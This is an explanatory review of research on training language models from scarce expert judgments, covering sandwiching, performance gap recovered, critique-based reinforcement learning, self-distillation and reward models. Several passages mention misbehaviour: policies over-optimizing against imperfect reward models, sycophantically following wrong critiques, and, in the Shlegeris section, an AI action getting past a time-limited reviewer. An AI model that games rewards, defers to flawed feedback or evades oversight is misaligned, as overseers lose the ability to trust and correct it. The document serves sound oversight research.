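# Turning scarce high-quality oversight into training signal for language models

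## Why careful judgment is scarce and how it reaches a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to behave as they want, which requires someone or something to judge what it writes. A program can sometimes do this by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known answer. No program can do it for a research plan or a short story, so the judgments worth training on come from people with expertise and time, or from a slow and costly checking process. Developers can get only a limited number of these judgments, far fewer than training can use. Researchers have developed a family of methods to get more training signal from them.

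Research proposals illustrate how much expert time training can require. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) paid 79 researchers in natural language processing to review proposals of roughly 900 to 1,200 words. Each review took 32 minutes on average and paid 25 dollars. Suppose a developer trained a model to write such proposals and had an expert score every attempt. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used on the order of 100,000 scored outputs when they trained models directly on an expert's scores. At half an hour each, that many scores would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person, and would cost 2.5 million dollars at 25 dollars per review. The 298 reviews that Si and colleagues collected took about 157 hours, or 0.3 percent of the time needed for that one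 training run.

Other tasks take longer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) allotted 45 minutes for an expert to compare two research plans. Reviewers in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) reviewed finished projects instead of proposals and needed 52.5 minutes each.

| What the expert judges | Minutes per judgment | Hours for 100,000 judgments | Person-years |
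|---|---|---|---|
| A research proposal | 32 | 53,000 | 27 |
| A pair of research plans | 45 | 75,000 | 38 |
| A finished research project | 52.5 | 87,500 | 44 |

Goel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a model to write research plans. They paid experts for 225 hours of work, with three experts for each of 100 research goals, and used all of it for a single evaluation at the end. Experts were too expensive and too slow to use during training.

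Language models can help with judging, but on tasks like these they are not yet an equal substitute for human experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had stated a confident preference. They estimate that human researchers agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time, which means that careful experts disagree with one another fairly often. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Goel and colleagues found a similar weakness in a jury of three leading models, whose majority verdict matched the human consensus with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. Signals this noisy can still be useful when averaged over thousands of outputs.

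### How a judgment changes a model

Three terms recur throughout this work. The *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a rule for producing outputs from prompts. The *expert* is the source of the scarce, trusted judgments, usually a person but in many experiments a stronger model. The *supervision budget* is the number of expert judgments available to a training run, or the money and time available to collect them.

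*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce examples. Developers collect prompts with good answers, which experts write or choose, and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) identifies two drawbacks: demonstrations take a lot of work to write, and they contain no information about how one response compares with another.

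In *reinforcement learning*, the policy generates outputs, each output receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the policy generate several outputs for the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each output's score. The result is the output's *advantage*. If eight plans for the same research goal average 6 points out of 10, a plan that scored 8 has an advantage of 2 and becomes more likely, while a plan that scored 5 becomes less likely. (The full algorithm also rescales these differences.) Scoring every output uses up the budget quickly. With 500 prompts and eight outputs per prompt, one pass through the prompts takes 4,000 scores, and 25 passes take 100,000. Old scores are of limited use because the policy's outputs change a little after each update.

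In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the policy writes outputs, people say which of two they prefer, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. The policy then trains against the reward model's scores. Experts spend their time on the comparisons, and the reward model can then score as many outputs as the run needs without more of that time. But the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that trains against it for long enough starts to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

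*Context distillation* moves the effect of a piece of text from the prompt into the model's parameters. Suppose an expert has written a page of criticism. A developer puts the page in the prompt, has the model write with its help, discards any output that mentions the page, and fine-tunes the model on the rest without the page in the prompt. Afterwards the model should behave roughly as if the page were still there. This suits a small budget for two reasons, and Ye and Benton make use of both. One piece of expert writing can yield several training examples, and because the examples are in the model's own wording, fine-tuning on them disturbs the model less than fine-tuning on somebody else's prose.

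### A fixed budget

The agenda by Shah and colleagues is Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match or exceed nearly all skilled adults on non-physical tasks. According to section 6.2, developers already have an expensive oversight signal that can distinguish good behavior from bad, and they must use it to build a system that behaves well. Their supervision budget is fixed, whether the limit is money for human raters, computing power for automated ones, or the quality of feedback that raters can give. So developers want data efficiency, meaning a large change in behavior per judgment, and generalization, meaning that the change carries over to prompts for which nobody judged a response.

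A policy can improve quickly on the prompts an expert judges without improving on new ones. For example, it might learn very quickly to write stories the expert rates highly for 500 prompts but show no improvement on the next 500, in which case the expert's work has produced little beyond the first 500 stories.

The first route on the agenda's list is reward modeling, which uses models trained on human preferences and, as general models have improved, models that developers simply prompt to grade. Work on data quality instead concentrates oversight on a small number of excellent examples; Shah and colleagues cite a project that got strong results from fine-tuning on 1,000 of them. Developers can also guide a model at inference time, while it is answering, without changing its parameters. They can prompt it, adjust its internal activations, or use extra computation to check an answer against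 a written policy. Prompts are the obvious choice, but they cost more to run and probably become less effective as instructions are added. Shah and colleagues think a fine-grained policy on refusing requests would likely not fit in a prompt.

Human judgment can also reach a model during pretraining. The agenda describes an experiment in which researchers marked sentences in the pretraining text as "good" or "bad". The resulting model was far less toxic than one that had ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Most people haven't tried such methods because pretraining takes so much compute.

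The remaining route is denser feedback, which collects more information from each expert judgment. A comparison between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits if draws are allowed, however long the expert thought about it. But an expert who has spent 45 minutes on two research plans knows much more than which one is better. They may have noticed that the first lacks a control condition, or that the second would take a year to run. A correction or a written critique conveys some of this. For long tasks, so does grading each step instead of giving a single grade at the end, because the step grades identify where the work went wrong.

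### Slow to judge, or beyond judging

Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers could verify that the text does what the client wanted, but it would take them a very long time. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) worry instead about a model that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code, which people could not reliably assess for honesty or danger. Much research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, addresses the second situation. It tries to improve the judgment itself, for instance by having two copies of a model attack each other's answers in front of a human judge.

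Methods for getting more training signal from a limited number of expert judgments don't correct the experts' mistakes. A reward model trained on mistaken judgments will tend to repeat the mistake on 100,000 outputs instead of 1,000. These methods are therefore useful when experts are slow but right, and it is unclear how often that will be the case as models improve.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues that the more central difficulty is the limited effort available to check each action. People could eventually work out whether any one AI action was good if they investigated for long enough, but AI systems will take too many actions for people to do this every time. A developer therefore has to set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem must be to go undetected. No developer would set that budget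 anywhere near the budget of the whole project, so in practice oversight will fall short long before it reaches an action that no investigation could assess.

Shlegeris grants that for arbitrarily subtle actions, being unable to afford an answer is the same as being unable to get one. But he expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model could do something dangerous that the project couldn't detect by spending its entire budget, though it could more easily get past a reviewer who has twenty minutes. Someone who expects models to leap far past human experts has less reason to accept this argument. But even if methods for judging superhuman outputs succeed, Shah and colleagues expect careful oversight of every action to remain too expensive.

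If the problem is quantity, the developer can choose how to divide the available hours. Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn more from each judgment, in which case the best plan would be to collect far fewer judgments and put far more effort into each. The 50,000 hours from the opening example would allow 100,000 half-hour readings or 10,000 five-hour readings. Which is better depends on how fast quality rises with time spent and how well the model learns from a smaller set. Shlegeris wanted careful research on that tradeoff and how it changes with model size.

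He also distinguishes throughput from latency. Too little throughput means a developer can't get enough judgments for the money, and too much latency means the judgments arrive too late. Hiring more experts helps only with throughput. If each of a run's 1,000 updates waits half an hour for its scores, the run lasts at least 500 hours, about three weeks, even with enough experts reading in parallel day and night. The developer can let training continue before the scores arrive, but then the experts are grading an earlier version of the policy than the one being trained.

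### Measuring what a method saves

To claim that a method saves expert judgments, a researcher has to know how well the policy would have done with all the judgments it could use. Nobody will pay for 25 person-years of expert reading to find out, so experiments use a strong language model in place of the expert. Its judgments are cheap enough to collect 100,000 of them, which lets the researcher compare training on many judgments with training on few.

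The set-up derives from *sandwiching*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes in full. In sandwiching, a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only check the results at the end. Ye and Benton use the word more loosely. Their expert is a strong model that takes part throughout training, their policy is a smaller and weaker model, and their reward model is about as capable as the policy. They count how many of the policy's outputs the expert has to look at.

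Ye and Benton call their stand-in for experts a simplification of real expert preferences, although its scores did vary when it graded the same story repeatedly, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model during development, but note that frontier developers would need human experts for that work because they have no stronger model. The savings in such experiments are therefore estimates by analogy for frontier development, the case that matters most.

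Counting judgments is half of the measurement. The other half is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced for a neighboring question: how well a strong model does after training on a weak model's labels. They put the weak model's own performance at 0 and the performance of the strong model trained on correct labels at 1. For expert budgets the same formula reads

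$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the cheaper method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with unlimited expert scoring} - \text{starting score}}$$

where the expert assigns all three scores. Suppose a policy begins at 50 points out of 100 and reaches 80 after training on 100,000 expert scores. A cheaper method gets it to 74 with 5,000 expert judgments. The cheaper method has recovered (74 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.8 of the gap, with 20 times fewer judgments. The 5,000 has to include the judgments the researcher used to monitor the run and decide when to stop, which can be a large part of the total.

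The fraction is less reliable when the gap is small. An error of 3 points in the middle score changes the fraction by 0.1 if the gap is 30 points, but by 0.5 if the gap is 6. The fraction is meaningless if the starting score is higher than the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) omits it in such cases. The ceiling can also depend on a researcher's choice. Ye and Benton found that very long training on expert scores led to mode collapse, in which a policy's outputs lose their variety, so they chose a cut-off by hand and used the score at that point as the ceiling.

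The "20 times fewer" figure also overstates the method's advantage a little, because it compares the judgments the method needed to reach 74 points with those that direct training on expert scores needed to reach 80. If direct training had passed 74 points after 40,000 judgments, the method would have needed one-eighth as many for the same quality.

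## Training a model on written critiques

A comparison carries its full bit of information only if the expert never errs. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and the expert picks the right one with probability *p*. The verdict then carries

$$I = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where *H(p)* is the uncertainty that remains because the expert might be wrong. An expert who is right 75 percent of the time supplies 0.19 bits per verdict, and one who is right 95 percent of the time supplies 0.71. One careful label is therefore worth nearly four careless ones, even if the careless labels all go to different pairs. (Three careless labels on the same pair give a majority verdict that is right only 84 percent of the time.) The human researchers whose agreement Baig and colleagues put at 77 percent would supply about 0.22 bits each time they chose between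 two proposals.

A verdict also carries little information when it is easy to predict. If a policy solves one puzzle in a thousand, a perfect checking program supplies about 0.01 bits per attempt, because the verdict is nearly always "wrong". With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts fail, because every score equals the average and every advantage is therefore zero.

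A critique can carry more information than a verdict of correct or incorrect because it can point to the mistake. If a solution has 32 steps and the mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, identifying the right one supplies 5 bits. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from competition mathematics. The model being trained had to choose 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007 and make the sum of their cubes as large as possible. It found the right choice (one 38 and the rest 1s), then added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly. A second language model, the critic, confirmed the plan and pointed out the faulty addition, and the first model's next attempt was correct. Training on only the word "incorrect" would have made the model less likely to repeat the plan as well as the faulty addition.

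A longer critique doesn't always help the policy more. Advice such as "check every case" fits almost any attempt, so it adds hardly any information. Some critiques describe faults that the policy would have fixed if simply asked to try again. And a weak policy may be unable to act on a critique at all.

### Revise, then fine-tune

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) first checked whether models could act on feedback. They asked versions of GPT-3 to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for a version with 6.7 billion parameters and about 1 percent for the smaller ones.

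The researchers then used the largest models to summarize 100 Reddit posts. They wrote a critique of each summary, and the model wrote 20 revisions with the critique in its prompt. They used a text-similarity measure to pick the revision closest to the critique, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions with the critiques removed. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of Reddit users 51 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test covered only 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

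A larger experiment gave less favorable results. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to compare two summaries of each of 5,000 posts, describe the most important fault in a third, and write an ideal summary themselves. The new human summaries were much better than the Reddit ones, which made them harder to beat. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 revisions won 31.3 percent of comparisons against them, while one fine-tuned on the annotators' own summaries won 28.9 percent. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 2.4-point lead is only about as large as its own standard error.

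With 100 critiques, the fine-tuned model did worse than the model that wrote the original summaries. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that this result differed from the first experiment's because the critiques were different. The researchers wrote the critiques for that 2022 experiment themselves and often described what a better summary should include. The hired annotators' critiques were more varied.

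The researchers also trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model. This beat every fine-tuned model at every dataset size, but it required generating 64 summaries for each one delivered. Combining the two methods raised the win rate to 50.8 percent. The critiques thus added information that the comparisons lacked, but on their own they did not produce better results than the same number of comparisons.

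The researchers also measured how much the critiques' content mattered. When they asked the model to improve a summary without giving it a critique, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4 percent of the time. Adding a critique to the prompt raised this to 63.9 percent, and picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1 percent. The model fixed the most important fault 49.6 percent of the time when it saw the critique and 30.8 percent of the time when it didn't, so many of the fixes didn't depend on the critique.

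### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Fine-tuning on revisions teaches the policy only from revisions that someone has selected as good. In February 2026 Song and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, published a method that puts critiques inside a reinforcement learning run, where the policy can also learn from bad revisions. Their policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. A model with 235 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques in place of an expert. For each prompt, training goes as follows:

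1. The policy writes eight first attempts.
2. The critic reads each attempt and writes a critique of fewer than 200 words. For mathematics and logic, the critique ends by stating whether the attempt was correct.
3. The policy reads the problem, its attempt and the critique, and writes a second attempt. Its instructions forbid any mention of the critique or the earlier attempt, so the result can stand alone as an answer to the original problem.
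4. A program scores both attempts, or a model judge does so for creative writing.
5. The training algorithm updates the policy.

If the first attempt is already good enough, the exchange normally ends there.

If ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the policy for both attempts, the policy mostly learns to use critiques, but users want a good answer the first time. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about which speakers are lying, this training brought second attempts to 64 percent correct. First attempts reached only 35 percent, slightly below the 37 percent reached after training without critiques.

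Song and colleagues solve this in two ways. In *self-distillation*, the algorithm treats the second attempt as if the policy had written it in reply to the problem alone. It makes good second attempts more likely as first answers and bad ones less likely. This is context distillation with a reward added, and it teaches the policy to produce the good second attempts without seeing a critique.

The algorithm needs an average to compare each second attempt with. GRPO would normally use the average score of the second attempts, but this fails when critiques work well. If 95 percent of second attempts succeed, all eight succeed in 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent, of groups. All their advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from two-thirds of the groups even if it still gets most problems wrong on the first try. Song and colleagues subtract the average score of the first attempts instead:

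$$A_i = s_i - \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_8}{8}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of a second attempt, and $b_1$ to $b_8$ are the scores of the eight first attempts at the same problem. If two of the eight first attempts are right, their average score is 0.25, so a correct second attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and an incorrect one has an advantage of −0.25. The advantage of a correct second attempt shrinks as the policy gets more first attempts right without critiques, and it is only 0.125 when seven of the eight are right.

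The second attempts come from a policy that has seen a critique, while the goal is to improve the policy that hasn't. Importance weighting, the standard correction for this mismatch, multiplies each update by the ratio between the probability of the answer without the critique and its probability with it. For long answers these probabilities are so far apart that a few answers would dominate the updates. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the logarithm of the ratio between them averaged 142 over a whole answer. Training was still unstable with the ratio capped, so Song and colleagues dropped the weights and accepted some bias in exchange for stability. They also tried imitating only the correct second attempts, much as Scheurer and colleagues had done with selected revisions, but this did worse than their full method.

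Their other method, *feedback modeling*, trains the policy to predict the critique from the problem and the attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. This may improve its answers even though it isn't shown a corrected solution, because predicting what a critic will object to requires representing what is wrong with its own work. Each critiqued failure also provides a paragraph of text to learn from. With rewards alone, the policy needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate reliably even one component of the update, where ε is its success rate, so a policy that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs around 1,000 attempts. Song and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of early training, that predicting critiques changes the policy's internal representations in directions that rewards barely affect, but they do not prove that these changes lead to better answers.

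### What the critiques added

The table gives first-attempt scores without any critique in the prompt. "Rewards only" is GRPO on single attempts.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shortest Path | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| MATH500 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
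| AIME24 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| LitBench stories (1–10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (1–10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains on the three puzzles are very large. In Shortest Path, the policy has to find a way through a small grid with obstacles. When trained with rewards only, it got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid, and adding critiques fixed this. Binary Matrix is a less clear case because ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, with critiques in between, already raised first-attempt scores to 0.95, which left little room for self-distillation and feedback modeling to improve them.

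In mathematics the critiques helped much less. The MATH500 row is for policies trained on DAPO-17K, a separate collection of 17,000 competition problems, and the improvement over rewards only amounts to between 11 and 20 more problems solved out of 500. Training on a harder collection gave a somewhat larger improvement, from 0.56 to 0.60 with self-distillation and 0.64 with feedback modeling. The puzzles, by contrast, used the same generator for training and testing, so a lesson from one critique had a good chance of applying to the test. A similar difference appears in creative writing. The policy trained on LitBench stories gained about two points on other LitBench prompts but less than one on WritingBench, which also includes business, legal and academic writing. (Feedback Descent, which improves the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, scored 8.25 on LitBench but did worse than the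 untrained model on WritingBench.)

The content of the critiques matters, provided that the training algorithm can teach it to the policy. Song and colleagues tested whether the policy was benefiting only from a second try and the knowledge that its first had failed. They replaced each critique with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. On both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, self-distillation with this sentence did clearly worse than self-distillation with full critiques. Under ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, replacing the critiques made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, presumably because that training barely improves first attempts with what the policy learns from critiques.

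### Rescoring the first attempt

The second attempt takes time to generate. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without it. In their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the policy writes an attempt and receives feedback. The same model then rereads the attempt with the feedback in its prompt and computes how likely it would now be to write each token, meaning each word or piece of a word. In this role the model is the *self-teacher*. The advantage of the token at position *t* is

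$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where *π* is the policy, *x* the question, *f* the feedback and $y_{<t}$ everything the policy wrote before that token. In one example, the policy has to write a function that returns the numbers up to *n*, and its code includes *n* itself. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that in its prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the code that sets the upper limit, and the rest hardly changes. GRPO would have penalized every token equally. SDPO gets a separate correction for each position from a single remark, and it does the same for the 100 likeliest alternatives at that position.

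Hübotter and colleagues used error messages and failed tests from running the code as feedback, rather than critiques from a stronger model. They also included a correct solution if the policy had found one elsewhere in the same group. On 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. In a shorter comparison, the model scored 39.9 percent with test output alone, 42.6 percent with its own correct solution alone, and 48.3 percent with both. Adding the original attempt to the prompt lowered the score to 44.5 percent, because the self-teacher then stuck too closely to that attempt.

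Most of SDPO's apparent saving over GRPO disappears when the models are tested on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems, using half of each problem's tests, and then evaluated on the same problems with the full set of tests. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with half of the problems held out. Across three models, GRPO raised the score on unseen problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points. SDPO learned faster at first on the training problems, but GRPO caught up after about 160 steps on two of the three models. In the same paper, after training on chemistry questions, SDPO scored higher than GRPO in chemistry (77.7 against 68.9 percent), but its average on physics, biology, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points, while GRPO's rose by 1.6.

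These results may not hold for written critiques, because neither team used any. Song and colleagues tested on new puzzles, and their method relies on a reward to decide whether each second attempt is worth imitating. But the results raise the question of why a model that can see a correct solution makes such a poor teacher.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, offer an explanation. They collected wrong solutions to logic and mathematics problems and had strong models mark the errors. Then they gave a self-teacher the correct solution and measured how sharply its predictions shifted just after the first error, compared with error-free passages of the same text. To remove the effect of having any solution in the prompt, they subtracted the shift caused by a solution to a different problem. On Knights and Knaves, a 1.7-billion-parameter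 model scored −0.17, where 0 means the error had no particular effect on its predictions. When they replaced the solution with a critique by GPT-5.2, the score rose to +0.75.

The critic had seen the same solution as the self-teacher, and in principle that solution contained everything needed to find the error. Finding it still requires comparing the solution with the attempt, line by line, to see where they diverge. A critic makes this comparison while writing, whereas a model that only assigns probabilities to an existing text has no chance to. When an expert writes a critique, the policy receives the result of a search that it might not have been able to carry out.

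Critiques also seem to help in training. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes work in which Kara and Ersoy had a critic copy the correct steps of each attempt word for word and rewrite only the wrong ones. A policy trained by a self-teacher given these corrections scored 5.27 points higher than one trained with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than one trained with GRPO.

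Self-teaching has side effects. The policy can pick up habits that make sense only when the extra information is present. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports models that referred to "the given solution" when they had been given only a question. Answers also tend to get shorter. Hübotter and colleagues saw this as a gain in efficiency, and gave an example in which SDPO used 764 tokens on a chemistry question and GRPO used 5,549. But some of the lost text may have been useful. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that this kind of training can make long-reasoning models worse at exploring alternatives before they answer.

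Some of the reported gains may not come from the extra information. Many current models can either reason at length before they answer or reply directly. In one common set-up, the self-teacher reasons at length and the policy replies directly, so the policy can improve just by picking up the teacher's reasoning style. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) calls this "reasoning arbitrage". Adhinarta and colleagues likewise found that a worked solution hardly changed the teacher's predictions in mathematics, and that the reasoning mode had a much larger effect.

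### Pooling several critiques

A policy often fails at the same problem in several different ways. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, put all the failed attempts in a group, along with their critiques, into one prompt. The policy then writes a group of revisions, which may combine a good idea from one attempt with a fix suggested for another. If none of the original attempts succeeded, the algorithm replaces one of them with a successful revision. Before the replacement, all the advantages were zero. In a group of eight, the revision now has an advantage of 7/8 and the seven failures have −1/8 each. The policy also trains on writing revisions, so the replacements should get better over time.

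Huang and colleagues tested this method, GOLF, on chat and creative writing tasks, where no program can check the answer. Qwen3-235B again provided the scores and critiques. The table gives average scores over several benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4o.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| The same, plus separate critiques | 40.9 | 67.0 |
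| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

The third row is Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that revises attempts using critiques alone. It used the same kind of reward as the second row, so the difference between the two rows is roughly what the critiques added when the policy used them separately, which was one point for Llama and nothing for Qwen. Pooling the critiques helped more, at least for Llama. But nearly half of GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO on Llama comes from one measure, the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

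GOLF also reached the final scores of comparison-only training in about 2.2 times fewer training steps. The saving in judgments can be much smaller, because at each step the judge scores the revisions as well as the original attempts, which can double the number of scores. If both methods sampled equally many attempts per prompt, the saving in scores could be as small as 10 percent, before counting the critiques. The faster training may still be worthwhile where the judge is a cheap model and computing power is the main cost, but the result is much less impressive for a developer who pays experts by the hour.

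### Strong critics and plentiful critiques

Song and colleagues' critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, so some of the gain may be ordinary distillation, in which a weak model is trained on a strong model's answers. Their examples support this. In one Shortest Path exercise, the policy's first answer was that the grid was impassable. The critique gave the complete route, square by square, and the policy's second attempt followed it. Feedback modeling is even closer to distillation, since it trains the policy directly on the larger model's writing.

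Other critiques revealed less of the answer. In a Knights and Knaves example, the policy had to classify five speakers and got two wrong. The critic explained that the argument was circular and suggested testing assumptions for contradictions, but it didn't give the correct classifications. The second attempt classified all five correctly, but its written reasoning never worked through the cases, so the result may have been partly luck.

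A direct test would fine-tune the same policy on the critic's own solutions and compare the results, but Song and colleagues' main comparison does not include this. The closest test is the 2023 summarization experiment, where the same people wrote both the critiques and the demonstrations, and training on critiques did better by about one standard error. This at least shows that human critiques can work roughly as well as demonstrations from the same people, which would be useful when an expert can spot the flaw in a research plan much faster than they could write a better plan.

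The method seems to need a critic that knows more than the policy. In Maniparambil and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 57 to 67 percent of wrong solutions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did so in 18 to 21 percent when it criticized its own work, and its critiques had much less effect on the self-teacher. Larger models were better critics of their own work, but still did worse than GPT-5.2. This is no reason to reject the method, since a human expert would know things the policy doesn't for most of the tasks in question. But a developer can't replace the expert with the policy itself and expect similar results.

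The number of critiques is a bigger problem for anyone with a fixed supervision budget. Song and colleagues processed 256 attempts per step, in 32 groups of eight. By step 616, near the end of the Shortest Path run, the policy had written almost 158,000 first attempts, and the critic may have commented on most of the ones that failed. Writing 158,000 critiques at five minutes each would take human experts about 13,000 hours. The reward-only run received no critiques, so the comparison shows what critiques add if the time needed to produce them is ignored. It does not show whether an expert with 500 hours should write critiques or give scores.

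Whether a written critique is worth the expert's extra time probably depends on the task. An expert who has just spent 45 minutes comparing two research plans could write down the main fault in a few more minutes, but for a short puzzle, writing the critique may take longer than checking the answer. Of the experiments described here, only the 2023 summarization study varied the number of human critiques. Its results improved steadily as the number rose from 100 to 1,000 to 5,000, with no sign that a few hundred would be enough. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that it remains unclear when verbal feedback lets a policy learn from fewer samples.

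### When the critique is wrong

Critics make mistakes. Even GPT-5.2, when given the correct solution, failed to point near a real error in at least a third of the wrong solutions it read. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. They base this warning on earlier research into sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user says.

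The damage from a wrong critique depends on how a method turns critiques into updates. The 2023 summarization method offers little protection because it selects the revision that best incorporates the critique, even when the critique is wrong. SDPO has no separate check either, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail to learn when feedback is misleading. Feedback modeling trains the policy to reproduce every critique, good or bad, but the reward on the policy's answers still pushes it toward better answers.

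Self-distillation is safer when a critique leads the policy to a wrong answer. The second attempt scores 0, so if a quarter of the first attempts were right, its advantage is −0.25 and training makes that answer less likely. If all the first attempts failed too, the advantage is zero and the wrong answer has no effect. GOLF has a similar safeguard because it only inserts revisions that the judge has scored as successful.

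This protection requires a trustworthy score for every second attempt. In mathematics and logic, a program can easily provide one. For a research plan or a short story, the expert would have to read the second attempt as well, which uses up the time the critique was meant to save. Otherwise the developer has to rely on a reward model or a model judge, and if that model makes the same mistake as the critic, the wrong answer will pass the check.

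## Reward models that imitate the expert, and where they fail

A few thousand expert comparisons can be enough to train a reward model that then scores millions of outputs, because the reward model starts as a pretrained language model. The pretrained model already represents many properties of a text, such as whether a summary repeats itself, so the comparisons mainly have to teach it which of these properties the expert cares about.

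In the most common design, the *scalar* reward model, developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The expert's verdicts contain no numbers, so training needs a rule that turns scores into predicted verdicts. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that the expert prefers A is

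$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The training loss for one comparison is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the expert's actual choice. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives A a 73 percent chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the expert chose A and 1.31 if the expert chose B. An unexpected choice also changes the model more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.73 if the expert chose B, compared with 0.27 for A.

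The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 points to every output for a prompt would leave it unchanged. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average anyway. A more serious weakness is that a comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred output is. If the expert always prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the difference in scores grows, even if A is only slightly better. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, suggest also recording the strength of each preference, which an expert could add in seconds.

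### Reward models that reason first

A *generative* reward model reads the prompt and both outputs and writes its verdict, "A" or "B", either immediately or after reasoning in writing. Developers can train the reasoning on expert-written explanations, which *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) describes as a costly addition to the labels, or they can use reinforcement learning with only the experts' verdicts. In the second method, the model reasons about a pair several times, and training makes the reasoning that ends in the expert's verdict more likely.

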